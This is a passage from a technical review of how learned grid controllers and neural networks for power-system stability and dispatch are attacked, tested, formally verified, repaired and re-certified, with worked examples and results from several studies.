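The gradient attack needs no access to the policy's parameters. If $L(s)$ is the policy's score for its preferred action in state $s$, the attacker estimates the effect of input $i$ by moving it slightly in both directions:

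$$g_i\approx\frac{L(s+0.01e_i)-L(s-0.01e_i)}{0.02}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 for input $i$ and 0 for all others. It then shifts each input in the direction that lowers the score.

Tjhay and colleagues measured robustness by comparing total reward, survival time and reward per action with and without errors. They also recorded how many actions changed and how similar the new actions were to the old ones. With a 20% chance of a new random error at each step, the agent survived about 95% as long as usual. The gradient attack left survival time and total reward above 90% of normal. The learned attacker reduced all three main measures to below 30% of normal.

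The learned attacker changed 53 actions per 1,000 steps, while random errors introduced at every step changed 34 and did far less damage. The number of changed actions doesn't explain this difference, which presumably came from which actions changed and when. A test with random sensor noise therefore reveals little about the effect of errors at the worst possible moment.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. Tjhay and colleagues limited the gradient attack to 10% because earlier work suggests that control-room software can't detect changes that small. The learned attacker could also replace measurements with zero or a very large number, which an ordinary data check might catch. Rerunning the attacks with such a check would show how much of the weakness remains.

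Their resilience measures describe how far the reward falls, how long it keeps falling and how long it takes to recover. Some of these make the learned attacker look mild, although it was the worst. It caused 0.38 drops in reward per 1,000 steps, compared with 0.62 for the gradient attack and 0.64 to 0.88 for the different levels of random error. This may be because a blackout ends the episode, so no further drops can occur. An auditor should read these figures only alongside the survival time.

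Tjhay and colleagues assessed the agent without retraining it, so they did not risk testing a repair on the failures that prompted it. They set no pass thresholds but propose setting them with decision-makers. These thresholds could then determine whether a system is certified for safe operation.

### Why an attacker can miss the worst outages

A learned attacker finds some failures, but its best attack may be far from the worst possible one. Dawson and Fan measured this gap for dispatch in *Adversarial optimization leads to over-optimistic security-constrained dispatch, but sampling can help* (2023). They repaired a set of generator outputs, voltages and adjustable loads rather than a trained policy, but the problem is similar to Pan and colleagues'.

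Let $x$ be the dispatch and $y$ the condition of every line, from normal to fully out of service. The severity $S(x,y)$ combines the cost of generation with a large penalty for violating voltage, generation or demand limits. Losing every line at once would be very severe but is extremely unlikely, so Dawson and Fan add the logarithm of the outage's probability density $p_0(y)$:

$$\min_x\max_y\ \big[S(x,y)+\log p_0(y)\big]$$

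A common approach alternates between an attacker and a dispatcher. The attacker makes its outages more harmful under the current dispatch, and the dispatcher adjusts to them, until neither can gain from a small change. Dawson and Fan did this with ten outages on a 14-bus grid. The final dispatch handled all ten without violating a limit, but when they tested it on a million random outages, 17.7% were worse than any the attacker had found.

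The attacker fails because it only searches nearby. Dawson and Fan illustrate this with the function $U(z)=z^4-0.5z^3-z^2$, which has a shallow minimum at $z=-0.544$ and a deeper one at $z=0.919$. A search that starts at any negative value and always moves downhill stops at the shallow minimum, where $U$ is about −0.13, and never finds the deeper one, where $U$ is about −0.52. If $-U$ were the severity of an outage, the attacker would report a worst case only a quarter as severe as the real one. The dispatcher adds to the problem by fitting the dispatch to the ten outages already found, so good results on those ten are weak evidence of how well the dispatch handles others.

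Ten fresh random outages would have been a better test. The chance that all ten would miss a problem affecting 17.7% of outages is $0.823^{10}$, or about 14%. But 17.7% is not a forecast for a real grid. A related paper, *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023), gives each line a 5% chance of failing, so on a grid with 20 lines, about a quarter of random scenarios have at least two lines out.

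### Sampling failures, then adjusting the dispatch

Dawson and Fan's alternative keeps the alternation but replaces the search for a single best answer with random sampling:

1. Draw a population of possible dispatches and a population of possible outages.
2. Resample the dispatches, favouring those with low average severity across the current outages.
3. Resample the outages against the best dispatch, with probability proportional to $p_0(y)e^{S(x,y)}$, so that likely and severe outages appear most often.
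4. Repeat for a fixed number of rounds, then choose the best dispatch.

To resample an outage, the algorithm proposes a small change

$$y'=y+\tau\nabla\log p(y)+\eta$$

where $p$ is the target probability density, $\tau$ is the step size and $\eta$ is random noise. The gradient term moves towards worse or likelier outages, and the noise allows the search to leave a local peak. A final accept-or-reject step keeps the samples close to the intended distribution.

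On the 14-bus grid, none of the million random outages was worse than the worst one in the final population, which completely disabled one line and partly impaired another. The new dispatch also had 9 times fewer limit violations after single outages and 7 times fewer after double ones. It still violated limits in some cases, and it cost more on average. The main gain was that the predicted worst case now matched the test.

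The million test outages were fresh, so this is one of the cleanest before-and-after comparisons among these experiments. The related paper uses a separate set of 100,000 random cases and also tests a dispatch optimised against random outages. That method, too, wrongly indicated that the power grids were safe. Random outages are good evidence only if the dispatch hasn't already been optimised against them.

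The search and the test both still assume that disturbances follow $p_0$. If the model treats line failures as independent but a storm brings down neighbouring lines together, the search may overlook those combinations and the test will rarely include them. Dawson and Fan acknowledge that their method requires a known distribution of disturbances and finds only failures that the simulator can represent.

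Repairing a learned grid controller this way would require $x$ to represent the policy's parameters. The related paper does this for small neural networks that steer a simulated aircraft and a robot arm, but its grid experiments cover only dispatch. Topology control would be harder because switching actions are discrete and the faster version of the method needs a differentiable simulator. A gradient-free version does not need one but usually converges more slowly.

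## Neural networks for stability and dispatch: counterexamples fed back into training

Some of the neural networks in the following studies predict whether a grid is stable, and others predict the cheapest safe settings for its generators, but none of them controls a grid. None of the studies tests what happens when a network's output changes the grid and the changed grid becomes the network's next input, so the results can't certify a closed-loop controller. The studies are still relevant because they automate the step from failure to retraining, which most of the topology experiments carried out only once.

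### 412 rounds of retraining on a microgrid

Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, trained neural networks to assess whether microgrids (small local grids) are stable, meaning that they return to their operating point after a small disturbance. Engineers can already test this exactly by building a linear model of the whole grid and calculating its eigenvalues, which describe how quickly disturbances grow or die out. All small disturbances die out if the largest real part of any eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is negative.

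The researchers wanted a condition that each bus could check using only its own parameters and those of its lines, because this is easier to apply to large grids. Their neural networks calculate a number $\phi_i$ for each bus $i$, and the intended rule is

$$\phi_i<0\ \text{at every bus}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\lambda_{\max}<0$$

If the rule accepts an unstable grid, it is dangerous. If it rejects a stable one, it is only too cautious. The training loss penalises both errors, but a version passes only if the tests find no unstable grid that it accepts. The cycle works as follows:

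1. Train the networks on 20,000 sets of grid parameters, using the eigenvalue test to label each set stable or unstable.
2. Draw new parameters until the rule has accepted 20,000 sets, and calculate the eigenvalues of each. Any unstable set is a counterexample.
3. If there are counterexamples, add them and some nearby samples to the training data, and retrain.
4. If there are none, test the rule on 40,000 newly drawn sets that it accepts (test set A) and on every counterexample that any test set A has ever produced (test set B).
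5. Stop if neither test reveals an unstable grid that the rule accepts. Otherwise, search new samples for counterexamples and retrain on those.

Test set B resembles the regression suite in the voltage example, and test set A resembles the certification test. The voltage team trained on its old failures, but Han and colleagues keep both test sets out of the training data, so a version can't pass test set B by memorising it.

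On the largest microgrid, with 123 buses, the rule first got through step 2 without a counterexample after nearly 300 rounds. It didn't pass both tests until round 412, so finding no counterexample in 20,000 samples was a poor predictor of passing the larger tests.

With 40,000 clean samples, the formula from the worked example gives 95% confidence that fewer than 0.0075% of accepted grids are unstable. This assumes a single test. If the researchers had planned for up to 1,000 rounds and divided the 5% error allowance equally among them, the limit would rise only to about 0.025%.

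The remaining problem is caution. The table shows how many stable parameter sets each rule accepted on the grid it was trained on, compared with an existing condition that other researchers had derived mathematically:

| Microgrid | Neural condition | Derived condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 buses | 95.5% | 82.1% |
| 33 buses | 46.3% | 25.6% |
| 123 buses | 15.9% | 6.55% |

(The paper defines this measure as the share rejected, but its training curves and conclusions make sense only if the figures are the share accepted.)

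On the 123-bus grid, the neural condition accepts more than twice as many stable cases as the derived one, but it still rejects 84% of stable cases. An operator who relied on it would turn down many safe configurations.

The researchers also tried each rule on the other grids. When they applied the rule trained on 4 buses to the 123-bus grid, 93% of the cases it accepted were unstable. The rule trained on 123 buses accepted no unstable cases on the two smaller grids. It also remained valid in 40 of 42 cases when they removed one bus at a time from the 123-bus grid. That is a good result for grids it wasn't trained on, but a certificate that allowed for the loss of any bus would have to exclude the other two cases or wait for another round of training. *Neural Decentralized Conditions for Power System Stability Analysis* (Han, Xu and Zhang, 2026) gives the same table of results, so it describes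 the same experiment, not a replication.

### Why a clean sample is not a proof

The 0.025% limit applies to the rule's error rate across randomly drawn parameters. Suppose the rule fails only when six parameters are all in the top tenth of their ranges. If the parameters are independent and uniformly distributed, this happens once in a million draws, and 40,000 samples have only a 4% chance of including a case. But a real microgrid's line parameters and inverter settings may stay the same for years, and if those six are all in the top tenth, the rule is wrong about that microgrid the whole time.

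In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) studied neural networks that predict optimal power flow, the cheapest generator settings that keep a grid within its limits. The proven worst-case errors were up to ten times as large as the worst errors found by sampling, and they occurred at the edges of the training input range. Training on a wider range than the one to be certified reduced these worst-case errors.

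In a second application, Han and colleagues combined proof with sampling. They trained networks to calculate an energy-like quantity that must never increase while a transmission grid recovers from a large fault. For small grids, initially with 6 to 15 buses, a solver searched the whole range of states and parameters for exceptions. This takes too long on bigger grids, so for those with 50 or more buses they checked only a sample. The final test used grids that were not in the training set, including 100 grids with at least 200 buses, each checked with 100 million samples. The networks failed this test three times. After each failure, the researchers added larger grids to the training set, and the networks passed on the fourth attempt.

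Han and colleagues argue that the proofs on small grids make validity on medium-sized grids "almost assured", because the same networks are reused for every bus and line. This is plausible, but the microgrid rules also reuse their networks, and the one trained on 4 buses failed badly on 123 buses.

### Bounding every output with two neurons

A very small network is enough to explain how a formal proof can cover every input. Suppose $x$ is solar output, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and a network with two neurons predicts a voltage:

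$$v=1+0.048\,(h_1-h_2),\qquad h_1=\max(0,\,x+0.5),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x-0.5)$$

The prediction rises between $x=-0.5$ and $x=0.5$ and then stays at 1.048, so it never exceeds a limit of 1.05. This is easy to see on a graph, but a network with hundreds of inputs can't be graphed.

The simplest approach is to bound each neuron separately. Since $h_1$ is at most 1.5 and $h_2$ is at least 0, the voltage is at most 1.072. This bound is valid but too loose to be useful, because $h_1$ reaches 1.5 only at $x=1$, where $h_2$ is 0.5 rather than 0.

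Bound propagation keeps track of this dependence by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. If a neuron's input $z$ ranges from $\ell<0$ to $u>0$, then

$$\alpha z\ \le\ \max(0,z)\ \le\ \frac{u(z-\ell)}{u-\ell}\qquad\text{for any }\alpha\text{ from 0 to 1}$$

In the example, the input to $h_1$ ranges from −0.5 to 1.5, so $h_1\le 0.75(x+1)$. For the other neuron, $h_2\ge\alpha(x-0.5)$. Together these give

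$$h_1-h_2\le 0.75(x+1)-\alpha(x-0.5)$$

If $\alpha=0.75$, the $x$ terms cancel and the right-hand side is 1.125. The voltage is then at most 1.054, which is much closer but still doesn't prove that the limit holds.

The last step is to split the range at $x=0$. In the lower half, $h_2$ is always 0 and $h_1$ is at most 0.5, so the voltage is at most 1.024. In the upper half, $h_1$ is exactly $x+0.5$, and choosing $\alpha=1$ gives a maximum of 1.048. Both values are below 1.05, so the limit holds for every $x$.

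CROWN, a widely used method, applies the straight-line step with a fixed rule for choosing the slopes. Its successor, α,β-CROWN, also optimises the slopes and splits the problem when necessary. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical run, in which the software first looks for a counterexample, then tries to prove the property with bounds alone, and finally splits the problem. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if it runs out of time, "unknown". For a certificate, "unknown" has to count as a failure to prove the claim.

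The software does well when the range of inputs is small. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for networks that predict optimal power flow. α,β-CROWN settled 68 of 69 cases, proving 62 and finding counterexamples in 6. In each case, load could vary only within a limited range around a point with a known feasible solution, and the tool had to determine whether any violation stayed within a set tolerance.

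Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition's main track gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did this once and solved 3,164 instances. An auditor would therefore want to know which version of the tool produced a proof, and preferably whether a different tool gives the same result. Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to produce proofs that other software can check.

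### Training on the worst-case bound

The bound is a formula in the network's weights, so a training algorithm can calculate how each weight affects it. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, added it to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{base}}+\Lambda\sum_{c}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{n}\nu_{c,n}$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{base}}$ measures prediction errors and violations on the training samples. $\nu_{c,n}$ is the bound on the worst violation of limit $n$ in class $c$ (for example, voltages or line flows). $N_c$ is the number of limits in that class, and $\Lambda$ is the weight on the whole term.

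In the two-neuron example, the bound before splitting was 1.054, which exceeds the limit of 1.05 by $\nu = 0.004$. Training could remove this penalty by lowering the factor from 0.048 to 0.044. But the original network never exceeded 1.05, so the penalty would change a network that was already safe, which can make its predictions less accurate. The new network would be easier to verify, though, because the simple bound would prove the limit without splitting.

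Training on counterexamples only penalises violations that a search has found. Li and colleagues say that this method often needs a carefully chosen starting point and can produce a network that is hard to verify. In their simulated quadrotor drone example, a model trained on bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The two methods can be combined by adding counterexamples to the loss as an extra check.

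Penalising violations on ordinary training samples also helps somewhat. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) reports that this reduced the proven worst-case violation of generator limits by at least 25% in a simplified linear model of the grid.

### Results on grids with 57 to 793 buses

Giraud and colleagues used the full AC equations and let loads vary between 60% and 100% of their nominal values. Their main network predicts the voltage at every bus, from which line currents and generator outputs follow by algebra. They trained it for 1,000 passes through the data. They introduced the penalties on voltage and current after 50 passes and those on generator output after 300, because useful bounds on power require tight bounds on voltage and current.

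The researchers trained the network using the fast CROWN bounds, then ran α,β-CROWN on the frozen network. That tool can only check whether a violation stays below a given threshold, so they found the worst violation by repeatedly halving the interval that might contain it. If a query timed out, they kept the last proven upper limit.

The table compares networks trained without and with the bound in the loss:

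| Grid | Line-flow violation, proven upper limit | Voltage violation, proven upper limit (p.u.) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 10.96 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 | 1.12× |
| 118 buses | 8.25 → 0.61 | 1.32 → 0.38 | 1.14× |
| 300 buses | 5.28 → 0.71 | 2.73 → 0.37 | 1.34× |
| 793 buses | 38.33 → 2.12 | 53.0 → 0.35 | 1.42× |

The best result is on the 57-bus grid, where line-flow violations disappeared for every combination of loads in the range. Voltage improved most on the largest grid, but training time there rose from about 20 hours to 28. That is practical for an occasional update but too long for the daily retraining that the researchers in East China recommended.

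The drop from 53.0 to 0.35 overstates how much the network's behaviour improved. A voltage 53 times the nominal value is absurd, and in 5,000 test cases the network trained without the bound never exceeded a voltage limit by more than 0.01. Most of the 53.0 probably reflects how loose the bound was. Although the network trained with the bound had a much smaller proven worst case, it did slightly worse on the test cases, with a largest violation of 0.05.

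The penalty also averages over all the limits in a class, so it can leave a few large violations while most are close to zero. On the 118-bus grid, over 70% of the generator limits had a proven worst-case violation below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but for one generator it was 10.8%.

### Why 0.35 per unit may be too large

If the permitted voltage range is 0.95 to 1.05, a width of only 0.10, a violation of 0.35 could mean a voltage of 1.40 or 0.60. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the 0.35 violation might have to be reduced before the method is widely used.

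The network's true worst-case error lies between the 0.05 seen in testing and the proven upper bound of 0.35. Even 0.05 is too much for a certificate that requires every voltage to stay within its limits. The 57-bus network would not qualify either. Its line flows are fully verified, but its proven worst case for voltage is 0.13.

The proven violations of generator limits are even larger, at 4.66 p.u. for active power and 6.72 p.u. for reactive power on the 793-bus grid. Giraud and colleagues consider these less serious because an operator can cap a generator's output. But capping it changes voltages and flows elsewhere, and the proof covers only the original prediction.

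The predicted voltages also don't quite match the demand they are supposed to serve. On the 793-bus grid, the network trained with the bound met each load's active power to within about 15% on average, compared with about 10% for the one trained without it. The errors largely cancel across the grid but remain at individual buses, so a proof about the predicted voltages applies to a grid with somewhat different loads. To cover the real grid, engineers would also have to bound the difference between the predicted voltages and the ones that result when the generators follow the prediction.

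The researchers also trained networks that predict only generator settings and leave the rest to a conventional power-flow calculation. The calculation meets demand exactly, but it repeats until it converges, so bound propagation can't pass through it. Only the generators' own limits could be verified. On the 300-bus grid, training with the bound reduced the proven violation of generator voltage limits from 2.33 to 0.10. The worst line-flow violation in the test cases rose from 1.20 to 1.77. The training penalty did not cover line-flow limits because they could not be verified.

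### When the grid changes

A proof of this kind holds for fixed weights, a fixed range of loads and a fixed grid. Giraud and colleagues calculate currents and power from the admittance matrix, which describes how the buses are connected and how easily current flows between them. A new line, an outage or a switching operation changes the matrix, so the bounds on line flows and generator outputs must be recalculated. The voltage bound depends only on the weights and the load range, so it would still be mathematically correct, but it would apply to predictions made for the old grid, and the new grid's voltages might be quite different.

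An N-1 claim would therefore need a separate proof for each outage. Some additions to the grid could also make the proof much harder. The researchers calculate that if a line has a reactance of only 0.0002 p.u., an error of 0.01 in the predicted voltage becomes an error of about 50 in the current, so adding one short line could make a useful bound worthless.

Changes in load require a new proof only if they go outside the certified range, for example if demand grows to 105% of its nominal value or rooftop solar pushes the net load at some buses below 60%. The existing network may still pass on the wider range, so engineers should verify it before deciding to retrain. They could also narrow the range to obtain a stronger claim. Narrowing removed nearly all the proven violations for the networks that predict only generator settings, but large violations remained even in a very small range for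 those that predict every voltage.

A proof that a line's flow stays below its limit still holds if the limit is raised, but it has to be repeated if the limit is lowered, for example because hot weather reduces the line's capacity. A change in fuel prices does not affect the proof, although the predicted settings may no longer be the cheapest.

The microgrid conditions are designed to tolerate more change. Engineers can alter inverter settings or line parameters within the tested ranges without repeating the tests, but they must still check that the new values satisfy the condition. The two failures after a bus was removed show that a different layout needs new tests. An inverter with a different type of control needs a new model of its behaviour, and therefore new training. Any retraining changes the weights and invalidates all the previous bounds. Repairing a closed-loop controller starts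 from the same problem.

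## Repairing or retraining a controller that fails: what must be proved again

When engineers cannot prove that a controller is safe, they can retrain the whole policy or change its actions only in the states that make the proof fail. Retraining can alter the policy's behaviour anywhere, so the old proof no longer applies. A local change leaves most of the policy as it was and may preserve part of the proof. *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (2023) requires the repaired controller to succeed from every starting state where the old one did, and aims for it to succeed from as many others as possible.

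The main experiments in this section involve simulated cars, spacecraft, drones, ships and robots, not power grids. To use these methods on a grid, engineers would need a model that reliably bounds the grid's next state after every action, with few enough variables for the calculation to finish. The controller would also need an action that can still prevent the failure. Some methods also require that the change affect only a known set of states, which is often not the case in grids.

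### Tracing a failure back to an earlier decision

Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, describe a local repair method called ReachECO. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one action in each cell. The researchers train these controllers much like neural networks, but can write each one exactly as a digital circuit. The verifier can therefore use the exact action in each cell instead of the loose bounds described in the previous section.

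An invented grid example shows how the method works. A line's loading must stay at or below 100% of its limit. Rising wind adds 6 percentage points to the loading in each of the next two steps, and the controller can remove at most 4 points per step by curtailing. Each cell covers 2 points of loading. The original policy removes 4 points when the loading is 96% or above and otherwise does nothing. The loading starts between 92% and 93%.

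1. Compute the reachable states. The policy does nothing at first, so the loading rises to 98–99%. It then curtails, and the loading reaches 100–101%.
2. Find the failure. Part of that last range is above the limit.
3. Look for a safe alternative. At 98–99% the controller is already curtailing as much as it can, so it is too late to prevent the overload.
4. Move back one decision and look for a plan that is safe for two steps. Curtailing at the start gives 94–95%. The original policy would then do nothing and reach 100–101%, but curtailing again gives 96–97%, which is safe.
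5. Patch the policy. It now curtails in the cells for 92–94% and 94–96%, and its other actions stay the same.
6. Verify again from the first affected step. Here that is the start, because the first decision has changed.

ReachECO also bounds the states between decisions, so it would catch an overload that appears and disappears within a step. When there are many failures, it collects the safe plans for each and uses a solver to choose one action per cell that works for all the failures, preferably one close to the original. If two failures require different actions in the same cell, it moves back further and searches for other plans.

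It can also record states from which no available action prevents a later failure, such as a loading of 99% in the example. Later searches avoid those states without recomputing the consequences. In one set of car experiments, this reduced the average time for repair and verification from 163 seconds to 29.

### What the repaired controller's proof covers

If ReachECO returns a controller, no path from the chosen starting states reaches an unsafe state within the chosen number of steps. The guarantee extends to all future steps if every state reachable at step $k+1$ was already in the reachable set for step $k$.

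Kresse and colleagues prove that the method finishes if the numbers of cells, actions and steps are finite and each solver call finishes. If it tries every action, it also finds a repair whenever its approximate bounds can certify one. Trying every action is usually too slow, so the experiments used short lists of actions, some containing only full braking. An answer of "unknown" may therefore mean that no repair exists, that the bounds were too loose, or that the right action was not on the list.

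The proof holds only if its bounds include everything the real system could do. For a grid, the bounds must allow for the measurement errors, delays and slow equipment that the Jalancourt test left out. The proof also covers only the unsafe states that engineers specify, so if they forget voltage limits, a patch could clear an overload by pushing a voltage out of range.

Patching a policy in some cells can change the results in other cells, even where the policy itself is unchanged. After a new action in a patched cell, the grid may enter an unpatched cell from a direction that never occurred before. The method therefore has to verify again from the first affected step, and engineers should rerun their regression suite even after a very small patch.

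### Results on cars and spacecraft

In the main benchmark, a car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle ahead. The researchers repaired five controllers with each method below. Some methods require advance knowledge of every state in which a crash is already unavoidable.

| Method | Knows the unavoidable crashes | Certified | Average time | Share of actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
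| Fine-tuning the same type of controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Fine-tuning an ordinary neural network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| ReachECO | No | Yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Further reinforcement learning on an ordinary network | No | No | 47 s | 41.4% |

(The last time excludes verification, which failed.)

The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, which use the same type of controller. Fine-tuning changed nearly every action, although it used safe examples from the original controller to limit unnecessary changes, and its average change was nine times as large as ReachECO's. Fine-tuning an ordinary network took much longer, partly because it used a different verifier, but the average change was no larger than ReachECO's. Every network given further reinforcement learning had at least one crash in simulation.

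REASSURE, an older patching method, made smaller changes than ReachECO, altering only 1.2% of an ordinary network's actions. However, that network was safer to begin with, and the verifier could not handle the patched version. With ReachECO, the controllers' average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, so patching for safety did not reduce performance in this case.

The second benchmark is a spacecraft docking task that takes more than 850 steps to verify. ReachECO certified each of the three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes. Another had been safe in only 75.9% of simulated runs from the starting region, and its repair changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

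In the third benchmark, a car steering between obstacles completed 1,000 simulated runs without a violation, but the verifier found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. Some of those cells lie in regions that the simulated runs almost never visited. The original actions there may have been dangerous, or the bounds may have been too loose to prove them safe, so a repair can change an action that was already safe.

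These systems have few variables. Dividing each voltage on a 14-bus grid into ten intervals would create $10^{14}$ cells for the voltages alone. ReachECO examines only the cells that the controller can reach, but Kresse and colleagues still consider larger systems the most important remaining challenge. A more realistic first use on a grid would be a controller that responds to one or two local measurements.

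### Retraining a policy and its certificate together

If the equations of the system are unknown, engineers can't compute reachable states, but they can still learn from simulated or recorded runs. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, retrain a policy together with a barrier function $B$, which gives every state a number. This function must be at least 0 in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state. Wherever $B\ge 0$, it must also satisfy

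$$\frac{dB}{dt}+B\ge 0$$

This prevents $B$ from falling below 0, so a system that starts safely can never reach an unsafe state.

A monitor watches the system and estimates $dB/dt$ from two successive observations. It flags any state that is unsafe or breaks one of the conditions. The researchers then retrain both neural networks on the flagged states, with a loss that penalises each broken condition. Another version of the monitor estimates the time until a violation, so it can also flag states in advance.

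One test of the method used a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The original policy kept the drone out of unsafe states 93.99% of the time. Retraining only on states that were already unsafe raised this to 96.61%, while retraining on states flagged by the barrier function raised it to 99.13%. The barrier function also flagged fewer states, 548 against 878, so states flagged before a violation seem to be more useful training data than the violations themselves.

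The result is still far from a safety proof. The condition on $dB/dt$ held 90.66% of the time after retraining, up from 45.38%, but a valid barrier function must satisfy it everywhere. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the repaired policy will be correct, or even better than the original. For a grid, the remaining 0.87% of the time outside limits would add up to about 76 hours a year.

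Sometimes only the certificate needs repair. In a test with one ship among 32 others, the policy was already safe almost all the time, but the barrier function serving as its certificate often violated the required conditions. The researchers retrained the barrier function on 15,000 runs, then on another 20,000, without changing the policy, and this greatly reduced the violations. Engineers whose proof fails should check whether the policy or the certificate is at fault before they retrain the policy.

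### Keeping part of a guarantee after the system changes

A certificate can also become outdated because the system has changed, even if the policy stays the same. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) calculates how much of a probabilistic guarantee still holds if the change affects only a known set of states.

The original certificate guarantees that the system reaches its target without entering an unsafe state with probability at least $\rho$. It uses a function $C$ that is at most 1 in the starting states and at least $1/(1-\rho)$ in the unsafe ones. $C$ must fall on average at every step until the system reaches its target or an unsafe state. The chance of ever reaching a state where $C$ is at least $m$ is then at most $1/m$.

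VeRecycle treats entry into the changed states as a failure, whatever happens there. If the lowest value of $C$ in those states is $m$, and $m$ is at least 1, the new guarantee is

$$\rho'=\min\left(\rho,\ 1-\frac{1}{m}\right)$$

If $m$ is below 1, none of the guarantee carries over. Lutz and colleagues prove that any higher guarantee requires changing the certificate or learning more about the new behaviour.

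In one example, a robot moves between two rooms of a warehouse with a guaranteed success probability of 88%. An obstacle then makes a third room unsafe. The lowest value of $C$ in that room is about 3.3, so the guarantee falls to 70%. The obstacle isn't in the robot's way, so the robot's real chance of success may not have fallen, but the certificate isn't precise enough to show this.

The experiments covered nine such movements with seven possible changed rooms. Training a new certificate from scratch took about 15 minutes on average, and VeRecycle took about a thousandth of that. For complete routes across the warehouse, made by combining movements, VeRecycle's average guarantee was 38%, compared with 20% for new certificates and 42% for refining the old ones. When the changed room was next to the destination, the guarantee was 24% with VeRecycle and 40% with refinement. It therefore makes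 sense to try VeRecycle first and refine the old certificate only if VeRecycle's guarantee is too weak.

On a grid, a suitable change might be a new inverter setting that takes effect only above 1.04 p.u. If the original guarantee is 99% and $C$ is at least 50 in all the affected states, the new guarantee is 98%. A new transmission line, however, changes how power flows in every state, including the starting states, where $C$ is at most 1, so no useful guarantee remains.

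A line outage can have similarly wide effects. *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I* (2020) analyses outages that leave the grid connected. Such an outage changes the flow on essentially every line in the same block, but on no line outside it. A block is a part of the network that the loss of any one bus would not split. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2020) found in *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part II* that an outage that splits the grid typically changes the flows on all remaining lines. Engineers might therefore keep some line-flow results for a separate block, but they would first have to show that the outage does not change the flows there.

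VeRecycle also requires the policy to stay the same, because $C$ has to fall on average under that policy's actions, and retraining could break this condition in any state. If a patch is limited to known cells, the controlled system behaves differently only in those cells, so the same formula should apply. Lutz and colleagues don't consider this case, and the formula would give a pessimistic answer because it counts every visit to a patched cell as a failure.

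### When some safe states become unsafe

After deployment, a new obstacle or a stricter limit can make previously acceptable states unsafe. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, draw a box around the new unsafe states and repair the certificate only inside it. They first adjust the last layer of the certificate's neural network. If that fails, they also adjust the policy inside the box, and as a last resort they retrain both there. They must also check every crossing into and out of the box, because two certificates that are valid separately may be incompatible at the boundary.

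In tests that added five obstacles in turn to each of four small control problems, local repair restored a proof every time. Full retraining succeeded only for the first obstacle, and only in three of the four problems. In those three cases, local repair was 17.3 times faster on average, ranging from about 3.5 to 26 times. After all five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than the original policy's.

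Unlike an obstacle, many new grid limits rule out states that don't fit into a small box. For example, tightening the upper voltage limit from 1.05 to 1.04 makes every state with a bus voltage between those values unsafe, regardless of conditions elsewhere on the grid. The "local" repair might then cover a large part of the operating domain.

### Reusing a proof about the network alone

Some methods save time by reusing the intermediate steps of an old proof. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, store bounds on the values at each layer of a network. After fine-tuning, they check whether each new layer still keeps its values within the old bounds. If every layer does, the old conclusion still holds.

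For example, the proof for the two-neuron network in the previous section established that $h_1-h_2$ never exceeds 1, and the predicted voltage was $1+0.048(h_1-h_2)$. If fine-tuning changes only the factor, to 0.049, the maximum voltage is 1.049, and engineers need to check only this last step. With a factor of 0.051, the maximum would be 1.051, which is above the limit of 1.05.

Cheng and Yan reused bounds from an earlier proof to check part of a network that guides a small self-driving vehicle. Checking a fine-tuned version took between 4% and 38% of the original time, assuming that the separate checks ran in parallel. When they kept the weights and widened the range of inputs, checking took at most about 5% of the original time. In the worst case, none of the old bounds hold and the whole network needs a new proof.

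*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) points out that no new calculation is necessary if the range of inputs shrinks. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the case splits from an earlier proof. For the two-neuron network, the verifier would again start by splitting at $x=0$ but would still calculate new bounds for each half. All these savings apply only to proofs about the network's output for a given input, so a closed-loop controller still needs a separate proof.

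### Guarantees that survive retraining

Another approach restricts the controller's design so that the guarantee holds for any weights that training could produce. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) does this for controllers that each respond to the voltage at their own bus. The response must have the same sign as the voltage deviation, increase with it, and have a slope below a limit $k_i$. Controllers with this structure always keep voltages stable after small disturbances. Engineers can therefore retrain the controllers without proving stability again, as long as the grid model used to set the limits $k_i$ is still correct.

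*Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (Saccani, Massai and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) extends the idea to networks that gain or lose components. It adds neural controllers to a simulated direct-current microgrid that conventional controllers already keep stable. The design limits how strongly the neural controllers can respond to disturbances, whatever their weights. When a unit joins or leaves, only the units whose connections change enough to alter their limits need new settings.

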